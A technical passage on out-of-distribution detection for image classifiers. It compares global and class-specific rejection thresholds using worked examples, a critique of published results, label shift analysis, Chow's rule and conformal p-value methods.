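The maximum logit is 5 points higher for A in every row. MSP is higher for A in the first row, equal for the two classes in the second and higher for B in the third. The margin's spread also depends on how the winning logit and its nearest rival vary together. If each has a standard deviation of 2, the margin's standard deviation is 2.8 when they vary independently but only 0.9 when their correlation is 0.9.

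The second and third rows are possible only if A's logits average well above zero. In a network whose logits average zero for every input, the maximum logit equals the average margin multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. With ten classes, if the mean winning logits of A and B differ by 5, their average margins differ by 5.6. The difference in scale therefore always changes the average margin in such a network, but it can still have little effect on MSP. If A's logits are 12, 7 and eight of −2.375, and B's are 7, 2 and eight of −1.125, both sets average zero and in both the second-highest logit is 5 below the highest. The MSPs are 0.993 and 0.991. Raising the temperature shared by all classes gives the lower logits more weight, so it can make the class difference show up in MSP. As the temperature approaches infinity, MSP ranks the inputs to such a network exactly as the maximum logit does.

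In real networks, MSP varies between classes. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that some classes tend to receive low-confidence predictions and others high-confidence ones, and Zhu and colleagues found smaller probability margins in harder classes. In at least one experiment, however, acceptance rates varied less across classes under MSP than under the maximum logit.

### Two other causes of misplaced confidence

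High confidence on unfamiliar inputs can arise even if all classes have the same logit scale. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$. The class with the largest slope eventually has the highest logit. Its lead over the other classes grows without limit, so MSP tends to 1. This happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes throughout a region.

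A fixed temperature only delays the effect, and a class-specific MSP cut-off below 1 eventually fails too. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values have limits, but the experiments found a similar problem with them. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor needed to scale random noise to 99.9% confidence was 8.1. After the researchers forced the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the noise images still had a confidence above 95%.

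Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by retraining the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Retraining also improved detection of SVHN images, raising the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.981, but it did not improve detection of CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to the training data (0.856 before, 0.852 after).

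The opposite error, rejecting a familiar input, occurs when familiar classes look alike. The dog photograph had nearly equal logits for its top three breeds, so its MSP was low, but switching to the maximum logit may be enough to accept it.

Class-wise correction can remove differences between predicted classes in the usual level and spread of a score. It can also help with similar breeds if nearly all images of a breed have low MSPs, because a lower cut-off for that breed would accept them, though it would also accept more OOD inputs assigned to the breed. If only a few of the breed's images are ambiguous, the correction does little for them because their scores are still unusually low for the breed.

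Subtracting a class mean, dividing by a class standard deviation or moving a class's cut-off cannot change the order of two inputs assigned to the same class. If two inputs are assigned to class A, and the OOD input has a maximum logit of 13 while the ID input has one of 11, the OOD input still ranks higher after any of these corrections.

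## One threshold for all classes compared with one for each class

Class-specific thresholds move errors from one class to another. Let $\lambda_c$ be the threshold for inputs assigned to class $c$. A global threshold gives every class the same $\lambda_c$. In both cases the overall false rejection rate is a weighted average of the class rates:

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \sum_{c} \pi_c\, F_c(\lambda_c)$$

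Here $\pi_c$ is the share of ID inputs that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $F_c(\lambda_c)$ is the share of those inputs that score below $\lambda_c$. The missed detection rate has the same form:

$$\text{missed detection rate} = \sum_{c} q_c\, \left[1 - G_c(\lambda_c)\right]$$

where $q_c$ is the share of OOD inputs assigned to class $c$ and $G_c(\lambda_c)$ is the share of those that score below $\lambda_c$. Developers can estimate $\pi_c$ and $F_c$ from held-out ID data, but they usually know neither $q_c$ nor $G_c$. The two sets of weights can also be very different, because a class that receives few familiar inputs may still attract most of the unfamiliar ones.

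### The example of classes A and B

As before, the maximum logit has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for class A, and 7 and 1 for class B. Suppose that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and that each class receives half of the ID inputs. A global threshold with a 5% false rejection rate then solves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda - 12}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(\lambda - 7) = 0.05$$

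where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The solution is about 5.71. This threshold rejects 0.08% of the inputs assigned to A and 9.9% of those assigned to B, so more than 99% of the false rejections come from B.

The 5% total depends on the two classes staying equally common. If B rises to 90% of ID inputs and the score distributions within each class stay the same, the total becomes $0.1 \times 0.08\% + 0.9 \times 9.9\%$, or about 8.9%. If A rises to 90% instead, the total falls to about 1.1%. The threshold also depends on the class frequencies in the held-out data. If A had made up 90% of those data, the 5% threshold would have been about 6.88 and would have rejected 45% of B. A rare class with low logits can therefore have a very high false rejection rate while the overall rate looks acceptable.

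To compare missed detections, suppose that the scores of OOD inputs are also normal, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 when the network assigns them to A, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 when it assigns them to B. In both classes, OOD inputs tend to score below ID inputs. Class-specific thresholds that reject 5% of each class lie 1.645 standard deviations below the class means:

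| Rule | Class | Threshold | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | A | 5.71 | 0.08% | 87% |
| Global | B | 5.71 | 9.9% | 4% |
| Class-specific | A | 8.71 | 5% | 36% |
| Class-specific | B | 5.36 | 5% | 9% |

The global threshold is more than three standard deviations below A's mean, so most OOD inputs assigned to A pass it. Raising it to 8.71 would fix this but would also reject 96% of the familiar inputs assigned to B.

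Class-specific thresholds reduce missed detections by 51 percentage points in A and increase them by 4.4 points in B. If a share $q$ of OOD inputs lands in A, the two rules miss equally many when $0.512q = 0.044(1-q)$, or $q \approx 0.08$. Class-specific thresholds therefore miss more OOD inputs than the global threshold only if fewer than about 8% land in A. When OOD inputs are split evenly, class-specific thresholds miss 22% and the global threshold misses 46%. When all OOD inputs land in B, class-specific thresholds miss about twice as many as the global threshold. The break-even point applies only to these distributions and to equal rejection rates in the two classes, which may not be the best way to divide a total rejection rate of 5%.

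### Results on seven classifiers

In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues compared the two rules on seven trained image classifiers with WideResNet, DenseNet or AlexNet designs. Two were trained on CIFAR-10, two on CIFAR-100, and one each on SVHN, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, can serve as ID data for one classifier and OOD data for another.

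Guarrera and colleagues compared seven scores: MSP, the maximum logit, energy, a Mahalanobis distance, ODIN, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) and a one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM). ODIN combines a temperature of 1,000 with a small change to the input before scoring. k-NN and OC-SVM learn from familiar logit vectors. k-NN measures the distance from a new logit vector to a nearby training one, and OC-SVM fits a boundary around the familiar vectors. The researchers chose the settings of these two detectors using the test ID and OOD data, so the k-NN and OC-SVM results are best cases.

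For each detector, the researchers set either one threshold to accept 95% of all ID images or a separate threshold to accept 95% in each predicted class. They then measured missed detections on up to 19 OOD datasets, including textures, fish, anime faces, sketches and training images cut into tiles and shuffled. The results for the maximum logit were:

| Classifier | ID acceptance by class, global | ID acceptance by class, class-specific | Missed detection, global | Missed detection, class-specific |
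|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 88.9–98.3% | 94.9–95.0% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 91.0–96.7% | 94.9–95.0% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 82.5–100% | 93.8–95.0% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 0.57 | 0.65 |

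On ImageNet, the global threshold rejected 27.1% of the familiar images in one predicted class and none in another. Energy gave similar ranges, as expected, because it is close to the maximum logit. The learned detectors were sometimes much worse. On the traffic signs, k-NN accepted 32.5% of familiar images in its worst class, and OC-SVM accepted 0.8% in its worst class. Unequal class rates therefore also occur with scores that don't use the largest logit. The paper gives no class acceptance rates for MSP.

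Class-specific thresholds lowered the average missed detection rate in 18 of the study's 45 combinations of classifier and detector, raised it in 15 and left it unchanged to two decimal places in 12. Only MSP, the maximum logit and energy were tested on ImageNet, because the other detectors were impractical there. For both CIFAR-100 networks, the rate fell with every detector except ODIN, for which it did not change. With MSP, it fell from 0.79 to 0.77 for one network and from 0.77 to 0.75 for the other. The largest changes were on the traffic signs, where the rate fell from 0.50 to 0.40 for MSP and from 0.83 to 0.66 for OC-SVM but rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for k-NN.

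The three simple scores worsened most clearly on ImageNet, where class-specific thresholds raised missed detection from 0.57 to 0.65 for the maximum logit, from 0.58 to 0.66 for energy and from 0.64 to 0.70 for MSP. These thresholds accepted slightly less than 95% of ID images in every class, so accepting more ID images overall doesn't explain the rise.

Guarrera and colleagues consider the differences in missed detection small and worth accepting for more even false rejection rates. That is reasonable for most of the CIFAR-10 results, where the average missed detection rate never rose by more than 0.04. It is harder to defend for ImageNet, where detection with the maximum logit missed eight more of every hundred OOD images. The choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is and whether the false rejection rate needs to be similar in every class. Jung and colleagues report clearer gains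 from a class-wise correction in road-scene segmentation.

Class-specific thresholds also affect OOD datasets differently, which averages do not show. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the average missed detection rate with MSP was 0.57 under both rules, but class-specific thresholds raised the rate from 0.48 to 0.56 on SVHN and lowered it from 0.52 to 0.46 on a set of resized scene photographs. With the maximum logit, class-specific thresholds raised the rate on 18 of the 19 datasets and left it unchanged on the other.

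The weights $q_c$ probably explain this, because the CIFAR-100 network assigned most SVHN images to a single class. The change in missed detection on SVHN therefore depended almost entirely on whether that class's threshold was above or below the global one. Guarrera and colleagues take this concentration as a further reason for class-specific thresholds, but it is a reason only if that class's threshold is higher than the global one. If the network assigns most OOD images to a class like B, whose threshold is lower, more of them go undetected.

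In another experiment, the researchers moved the global threshold for the CIFAR-100 WideResNet up or down at random, by at most half the distance to the most extreme class-specific threshold. The global rule then often missed more OOD images than the class-specific rule. The comparison is uneven because the researchers did not move the class-specific thresholds. It also leaves out false rejections, which a lower global threshold reduces.

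### Were the thresholds fitted to the test images?

On CIFAR-10, the class-specific thresholds accepted between 94.9% and 95.0% of the familiar images in every class, with a standard deviation across classes of 0.03 percentage points. Such close agreement is implausible for new images. CIFAR-10 has about 1,000 test images per class. Even if a threshold accepted exactly 95% of all possible images in a class, the share in a sample of 1,000 would have a standard deviation of

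$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} = 0.0069$$

or 0.69 percentage points, more than 20 times the reported spread.

A threshold estimated from a separate sample would add its own error. When a developer uses $n$ examples to set a threshold meant to reject a share $\alpha$ of new ones, the true acceptance rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $n + 1 - l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the standard deviation is again 0.69 points. Finite samples add error twice, first in setting the threshold and then in measuring the result (*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, 2026). Together the two errors would give a standard deviation of about 0.97 points.

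*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains that developers usually set thresholds on separate validation data, but does not state which data produced these acceptance rates. The numbers suggest that the researchers used the test images themselves. In that case the only deviation from 95% comes from rounding, because a detector can accept only a whole number of images. For a class with $n$ images, the rounding error is spread roughly evenly between 0 and $1/n$, with a standard deviation of $1/(n\sqrt{12})$. This matches the reported figures closely:

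| ID data | Test images per class | Reported spread | Spread from rounding alone | Spread in new test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 1,000 | 0.03 points | 0.03 points | 0.69 points |
| CIFAR-100 | about 100 | 0.31 points | 0.29 points | 2.2 points |
| ImageNet | about 50 | 0.63 points | 0.58 points | 3.1 points |

The last column assumes that every threshold is exactly right and counts only the error from a limited test sample. Another sign that the thresholds may have been fitted to the test scores is that, for each classifier, the minimum, maximum and standard deviation under class-specific thresholds are identical for every detector in the paper's table. Detectors that rank images differently would not agree so exactly on new data, but they would if each threshold had been fitted to the test scores, because the acceptance rate would then depend only on the number of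 images in the class.

The near-perfect equality is therefore weak evidence of how even the class rates would be in use. Part of the spread under the global threshold is also due to chance. On ImageNet the standard deviation was 4.82 points. Sampling error alone could produce about 3.1 points, and because the variances of independent errors add, the remaining spread is about 3.7 points. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation reduces the WideResNet's 1.89 points to about 1.8. Chance also exaggerates the extremes. If every ImageNet class had a true acceptance rate of 95% and 50 test images, the lowest observed rate among the thousand classes would typically be 82% or 84%. The observed minimum was 72.9%, so real differences between classes are still likely.

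On new data, the advantage of class-specific thresholds would depend on how many examples per class were used to set them. With 1,000 examples per class, the true acceptance rates would have a spread of about 0.7 points, well below the 1.8 points with the global threshold on CIFAR-10. With 50 examples per class, the spread would be about 2.7 points, not far below the 3.7 on ImageNet. Guarrera and colleagues warn that it is hard to set meaningful thresholds for classes with very few examples.

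### When class frequencies change

Label shift occurs when class frequencies change after deployment but the inputs within each true class keep the same distribution. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. During an outbreak, the share of patients with pneumonia may rise sharply, while the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

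Label shift, a change in class frequencies, was Guarrera and colleagues' main motivation for class-specific thresholds. To simulate it, they drew 100,000 pairs of random class frequencies for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. They set a global threshold for 5% false rejection under the first set of frequencies and measured the rate under the second. The measured rates spread further from 5% as the two sets became less alike, with deviations of about one percentage point. A rise from 5% to 6% means a fifth more false rejections, or 10,000 more per million familiar inputs.

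The overall false rejection rate is a weighted average of the rates for each predicted class. If those class rates stay fixed, the overall rate must lie between the lowest and highest of them, which are 2.5% and 8.8% for this network and 0% and 27.1% for the ImageNet network. Guarrera and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit the difference between classes by sending many familiar inputs from a class with a high false rejection rate, overwhelming whoever checks the alarms.

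A second simulation multiplied the number of test images in each class by a random factor between 1 and 10, and repeated this 1,000 times. Class-specific thresholds kept the false rejection rate in every predicted class close to 5%. With a single global threshold, the rates varied between classes and, within each class, between repetitions. A fixed threshold would leave the rate for a class's correctly classified images unchanged, so much of the variation within classes probably came from resetting the threshold in each repetition. In deployment, the threshold usually stays fixed while the class frequencies change.

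### Misclassified inputs limit the protection

Even with class-specific thresholds, the overall rate can move away from 5% under label shift, because the rate within each predicted class can change. Label shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each true class unchanged, but the thresholds apply to predicted classes, which match the true classes only if the classifier makes no errors.

Lipton and colleagues show that label shift does not change how likely a classifier is to assign an input of a given true class to each predicted class. It does change the mix of true classes within a predicted class, and Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, derive the new mix for any group defined by the classifier's output. They multiply each true class's share of the group by the factor by which that class's overall frequency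 has changed, then rescale the shares to add up to 1.

Suppose that the classifier assigns 10% of true A inputs to B but never assigns a true B input to A. Each true class supplies half of the ID inputs at first. The threshold for A rejects 5% of the inputs assigned to A, all of them correctly classified. Among inputs assigned to B, the threshold rejects 30% of the misclassified ones and 2.5% of the correct ones. Misclassified inputs make up one eleventh of this group, so its false rejection rate is also 5%. The rates change with the frequencies of the true classes:

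| Inputs | A and B equally common | 90% A | 90% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Assigned to B | 5% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| All ID inputs | 5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |

When class A's share of the inputs rises to 90%, misclassified A inputs grow from 9% to 47% of the inputs assigned to B, and the false rejection rate in that group triples. The overall false rejection rate also changes, because the detector rejects 7.5% of true A inputs and 2.5% of true B inputs, and these two rates average 5% only when the classes are equally common.

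Misclassified inputs are likely to have lower scores than correct ones, which is why MSP can flag them. In experiments with CIFAR-10, *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) found that misclassified images and OOD images had similar detection-error curves as the threshold changed. The size of the problem depends on how often the classifier errs and how unevenly its errors are spread across classes. It should be modest for an accurate CIFAR-10 network, but could be large for the ImageNet classes that networks often confuse. Class-specific thresholds performed well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in simulations by Guarrera and colleagues, but fitting the thresholds to the test images may have hidden some of the problem.

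### Protecting the true classes

A detector can avoid grouping by predicted class by testing each class separately. For each class $k$, the developer uses only held-out examples whose true label is $k$ to set a threshold on a score for that class. A new input counts as compatible with every class whose threshold it passes, and the detector rejects it only if it passes none. An input of true class $k$ fails its own class's test at most 5% of the time on average, so the detector rejects it no more often than that, however common the class becomes.

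Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, developed a method of this kind for data in which the known classes may change in frequency and an unknown class may appear. It trains a separate model for each known class to tell that class's training examples from a batch of unlabelled new inputs, and uses the model's output as the score. The method therefore needs unlabelled data from deployment.

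*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested thresholds set separately for each true class on artificial data with 10 and 60 classes. Under pure label shift, the share of inputs whose prediction set included the true label stayed near the 90% target. According to the paper, this does not make the overall share constant. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that if every class has the same error limit, the overall error stays below that limit for any class frequencies, though it can still vary below it.

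Testing every class gives an OOD input more chances to pass. Suppose the tests use logits, with thresholds of 8.71 for A and 5.36 for B. If an OOD input has logits of 8 for A and 6 for B, a detector that tests only the predicted class, A, would reject it because 8 is below A's threshold. A detector that tests both classes would accept it as a possible B, because 6 is above B's threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas similarly expect more labels per input when classes are hard to separate. They also note that dividing the held-out data by class wastes information when there are many classes.

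The alternative is to estimate the new class frequencies and weight the held-out examples to match when setting the thresholds. Lipton and colleagues estimate the frequencies from the classifier's predicted labels for new inputs. In the example above, the classifier assigns B to a tenth of true A inputs and to all true B inputs. If it labels 19% of new inputs as B, the share $a$ of true A inputs satisfies $0.1a + (1 - a) = 0.19$, so $a = 0.9$. In two tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas, one on simulated data and one on wine-quality ratings, such weights brought the error rate of prediction sets back close to its target after label shift.

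This estimate is valid only if every new input belongs to a known class, which cannot be assumed in OOD detection. If 10% of the new inputs were OOD and the classifier assigned all of them to B, the share labelled B would rise from 19% to 27.1%. The estimated share of A among ID inputs would then be 81% instead of the true 90%, and the new thresholds would be based on the wrong class frequencies.

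## How class-specific thresholds should be set

Class-specific thresholds can reject different shares of ID inputs in different classes. A developer willing to reject 5% of all ID inputs could reject more from class A and fewer from class B, or return to a single threshold. C. K. Chow's classic 1970 theory of rejection favours a single threshold, but under conditions that OOD detection does not meet.

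### Chow's rule and its conditions

Chow's rule assumes that the classifier outputs the exact probability of every class given the input. The rule accepts the input if the highest of these probabilities is at least $T$ and rejects it otherwise, with the same $T$ for every class. An input whose highest probability is 0.7 has a 30% chance of getting the wrong label, whichever class has that probability. Suppose another rule accepted this input and rejected one with a highest probability of 0.9. Swapping the two decisions would cut the expected number of errors by 0.2 without changing the number of rejections. So no other rule can make fewer errors on average at the same rejection rate.

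In *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, Dalitz (2009) sets out Chow's result that if a rejection is $\beta$ times as bad as an error, the best $T$ is $1 - \beta$. For example, if a rejection is a tenth as bad, the best $T$ is 0.9.

Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) argue in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that several thresholds can then do better than one. Suppose that MSP is 0.1 too high for inputs assigned to A and 0.05 too low for those assigned to B, and that the developer wants to reject every input whose true probability of a correct label is below 0.8. The developer then needs a threshold of 0.9 for A and 0.75 for B. A single threshold of 0.8 would accept some A inputs with a true probability of only 0.7 and reject some B inputs with a true probability of almost 0.85.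 Separate thresholds work here because MSP still ranks the inputs within each class correctly, and no set of thresholds could fully correct errors that changed that ranking.

Fumera and colleagues state that for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds gives accuracy at least as high as Chow's rule. This is trivially true because Chow's rule is the case where all thresholds are equal, so the useful question is how much accuracy the best set adds. They tested this on radar and optical images of farmland near Feltwell, England, using two classifiers and five classes such as potatoes and bare soil. Their search raised the thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the change that gained the most accuracy per additional rejection. Class thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels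 they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit noise in a sample more closely than one can, so the gain on new pixels would probably be smaller.

### Why neither result settles the OOD case

Both results concern mistakes between known classes. Even exact class probabilities can be useless for recognising an input that belongs to none of those classes. Suppose two equally common classes each produce a single, normally distributed measurement, with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A measurement of 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, but the exact probability of the second class differs from 1 by only about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so Chow's rule accepts the input at any practical threshold.

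Dalitz distinguishes rejection for ambiguity, which Chow studied, from rejection for distance, which is meant for unknown classes. He points out that nobody can estimate the distribution of unknown classes from training data. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule when misclassified ID inputs and accepted OOD inputs are both penalized. The rule uses the highest class probability and the ratio of the input's density under the ID distribution to its density under the OOD distribution. If there is no penalty for accepting OOD inputs, the rule becomes Chow's. If only OOD detection matters, it uses only the density ratio. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also treats test inputs as a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and recovers the ordinary reject option when the OOD share is zero.

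### Minimising missed detections

The same density ratio determines the best class thresholds. Let $f_c$ and $g_c$ be the densities of the score for ID and OOD inputs assigned to class $c$. As before, $\pi_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of ID and OOD inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. The aim is to minimise the missed detection rate while holding the overall false rejection rate at $\alpha$:

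$$\min_{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K} \; \sum_c q_c\left[1 - G_c(\lambda_c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c \pi_c F_c(\lambda_c) = \alpha$$

Raising $\lambda_c$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ catches a further $q_c g_c(\lambda_c)\,\varepsilon$ of the OOD inputs and rejects a further $\pi_c f_c(\lambda_c)\,\varepsilon$ of the ID inputs. If the ratio of these two quantities were higher in A than in B, the developer could raise A's threshold and lower B's, keep the overall false rejection rate the same and catch more OOD inputs. At the best thresholds, no such exchange helps, so

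$$\frac{q_c\, g_c(\lambda_c)}{\pi_c\, f_c(\lambda_c)} = \kappa \quad \text{for every class } c$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. The condition gives a minimum if the ratio falls as the score rises in every class. This happens when OOD inputs tend to score lower and the two distributions are normal with equal spread. If a class's ratio is below $\kappa$ at every score, the detector should reject no inputs in that class.

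When both kinds of input are split evenly between A and B, the logarithm of the ratio is $10 - \lambda_A$ in A and $16.5 - 3\lambda_B$ in B. Setting these equal gives $\lambda_A = 3\lambda_B - 6.5$. An overall false rejection rate of 5% then requires thresholds of about 9.0 in A and 5.17 in B, which make the ratio 2.7 in both classes. At the global threshold of 5.71, the ratio was about 73 in A and 0.5 in B, which is why moving rejections from B to A helped so much.

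The best thresholds depend on where the OOD inputs go. The last column of this table assumes that the network assigns 90% of them to B:

| Thresholds | ID inputs rejected in A and B | Missed detection, OOD split evenly | Missed detection, 90% of OOD in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.1%, 9.9% | 45.8% | 12.6% |
| Equal rejection rates | 5%, 5% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Best for an even split | 6.7%, 3.3% | 21.5% | 14.1% |
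| Best for 90% in B | 2.3%, 7.7% | 27.7% | 10.2% |

Equal rejection rates come within about one percentage point of the best result in both cases. Thresholds tuned for an even split do worse than a single threshold if most OOD inputs land in B. Since developers rarely know $q_c$ or $g_c$, fairness between classes or stability when class frequencies change is a better reason to use equal rates than catching the most OOD inputs.

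Class-specific thresholds can reduce false rejections but miss more OOD inputs. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label each pixel in microscope images of mouse liver as healthy or as one of several known pathologies. The OOD pixels showed dying cells or slide-preparation faults. With a score based on the distance to the predicted class's mean features, a single threshold rejected 28.1% of known-pathology pixels as OOD. Class-specific thresholds cut this to 3.6% but raised the missed detection rate from 1.0% to 10.6%.

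Part of both changes may come from a looser overall cut-off. Graf and colleagues chose the acceptance rate for each method on validation data, and it was 98.6% for the single threshold but 99.6% for the class thresholds. Their results for the maximum logit are easier to interpret because the rate was 99.8% for both the single and class thresholds. Class-specific thresholds there lowered missed detection from 46.6% to 40.7% and raised the share of known-pathology pixels rejected as OOD from 2.1% to 2.8%.

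The researchers prefer class thresholds for the distance score because known pathologies are likely to be more common than unknown ones. Their figures support this preference if the two errors are equally harmful. Excluding healthy tissue, class thresholds produce fewer total errors unless OOD pixels are more than about two and a half times as common as pixels of known pathologies.

### One cut-off on the percentile

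Thresholds with equal rejection rates are equivalent to a single threshold on a different score. Define an input's percentile as the share of ID inputs assigned to the same class that score no higher than it does:

$$u(x) = F_{\hat{y}(x)}\big(S(x)\big)$$

If $\lambda_c$ is the score below which a share $\alpha$ of class $c$'s ID inputs fall, and scores vary continuously, then $S(x) \ge \lambda_c$ exactly when $u(x) \ge \alpha$. A single cut-off, $\alpha$, therefore replaces the $K$ thresholds. A maximum logit of 9 is at the 6.7th percentile in A but the 97.7th in B. In the earlier pair, the ID input with a maximum logit of 6 in B now ranks above the OOD input with one of 9 in A, because 6 is at the 15.9th percentile in B.

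Several recent detectors use this idea. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) sets every class's threshold at the same quantile of that class's scores, which leaves only the quantile to tune and requires no examples of unknown species. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) converts a p-value, which is closely related to a percentile, into an OOD score with one cut-off.

A single score also makes it possible to compute AUROC, which a fixed list of $K$ thresholds does not. The result has a simple form. Within every class, ID percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random ID input beats an OOD input at percentile $u$ with probability $1 - u$. Averaging over the OOD inputs gives

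$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_c q_c\, \text{AUROC}_c$$

where $\text{AUROC}_c$ compares only the ID and OOD inputs assigned to class $c$. In the example it is 92.1% for A and 98.3% for B, so the percentile's AUROC is 95.2% when OOD inputs are split evenly. The raw maximum logit reaches only 80.8%, mainly because most OOD inputs assigned to A outscore ID inputs assigned to B. The formula also gives a limit: switching to percentiles cannot raise AUROC above that of the class in which the score already ranks inputs best.

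The density of ID percentiles is 1 in every class, so the condition for minimising missed detections depends only on $q_c/\pi_c$ and the density of OOD percentiles at the cut-off. Equal rejection rates satisfy this condition if the product of these two quantities is the same in every class. This holds, for example, when OOD inputs are distributed over the classes in the same proportions as ID inputs and have the same distribution of percentiles in each class. A developer who does not know how the classes differ in these respects might reasonably start from that assumption.

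### How many examples a cut-off needs

The actual false rejection rate of an estimated 5% cut-off follows a beta distribution, like the acceptance rates discussed earlier. With 50 held-out examples, the cut-off is the second-lowest score and the distribution's parameters are 2 and 49. With 1,000, it is the 50th-lowest score and the parameters are 50 and 951.

| Held-out examples in the class | Average false rejection rate | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of outcomes |
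|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9% | 2.7 points | 0.7–9.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.9–6.2% |

With 50 examples, a class's actual false rejection rate has a 3.4% chance of exceeding 10%, twice the target. In a problem with a thousand classes, about 34 would be expected to exceed 10%, and the developer cannot tell which ones without more data.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) offers a more conservative method, which lowers the threshold until the false rejection rate stays within its target with a chosen probability. To keep the rate at or below 5% with at least 90% probability, the threshold must be the lowest of the 50 scores, or the 41st-lowest of the 1,000. These thresholds give average false rejection rates of 2.0% and 4.1%. Lowering the threshold also means missing more OOD inputs, especially in small classes. A threshold that rejects 2% of the ID inputs assigned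 to A misses 52% of the OOD inputs assigned there, compared with 36% for one that rejects 5%.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction turns these finite-sample rules into a general method. For an input assigned to class $c$, it counts how many of that class's $n_c$ held-out ID scores are no higher than the new score:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n_c + 1}$$

This p-value is an estimate of the percentile $u(x)$, and the detector rejects the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$. *GridAnchor*, a system for checking messages from AI agents that manage an energy system, uses such p-values because its logits are distributed differently for different types of claim, such as those about load or voltage. For each type, *GridAnchor* (2026) proves a bound that takes this form when the groups are predicted classes:

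$$\Pr\left(p(x) \le \alpha \mid x \text{ is ID},\; \hat{y}(x) = c\right) \le \alpha$$

If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at least $\alpha - 1/(n_c + 1)$. The proof requires the held-out scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when all the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. The distribution can have any shape, and the classifier can be of any quality.

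The probability is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new inputs, so a class with 50 examples can have a true rate of 9%, as in the table, even though the average over all sets is below 5%.

Most class-conditional conformal methods instead test every class as the possible true label, as described earlier, and return a prediction set of the labels that pass. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows why one threshold is often not enough. With a 90% target on ImageNet, prediction sets from one threshold contained the true label for 89.8% of images overall, but for 99.2% of flamingos and only 50.8% of water jugs. Separate thresholds guarantee at least 90% for every true class, on average over held-out sets.

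At $\alpha = 0.05$, a class needs at least 19 held-out examples. With fewer, its smallest possible p-value is above 0.05, so the detector never rejects an input assigned to that class. If the detector instead tests each class as the possible true class and rejects an input only when the prediction set is empty, a single class with too few examples makes it accept every input, because that class is in every prediction set.

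### Sharing data between classes

Ding and colleagues pool the data of classes with similar score distributions. They set aside part of the held-out data and describe each class by several quantiles of its scores. They then group classes with similar quantiles using k-means, giving more weight to classes with more examples. They use the remaining held-out data to compute one threshold for each cluster. Classes with too few examples to place in a cluster get the threshold computed from all classes.

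The guarantee then applies to the cluster as a whole. For a single class it weakens to $1 - \alpha - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a gap of 0.03, a class's error rate could reach 8%.

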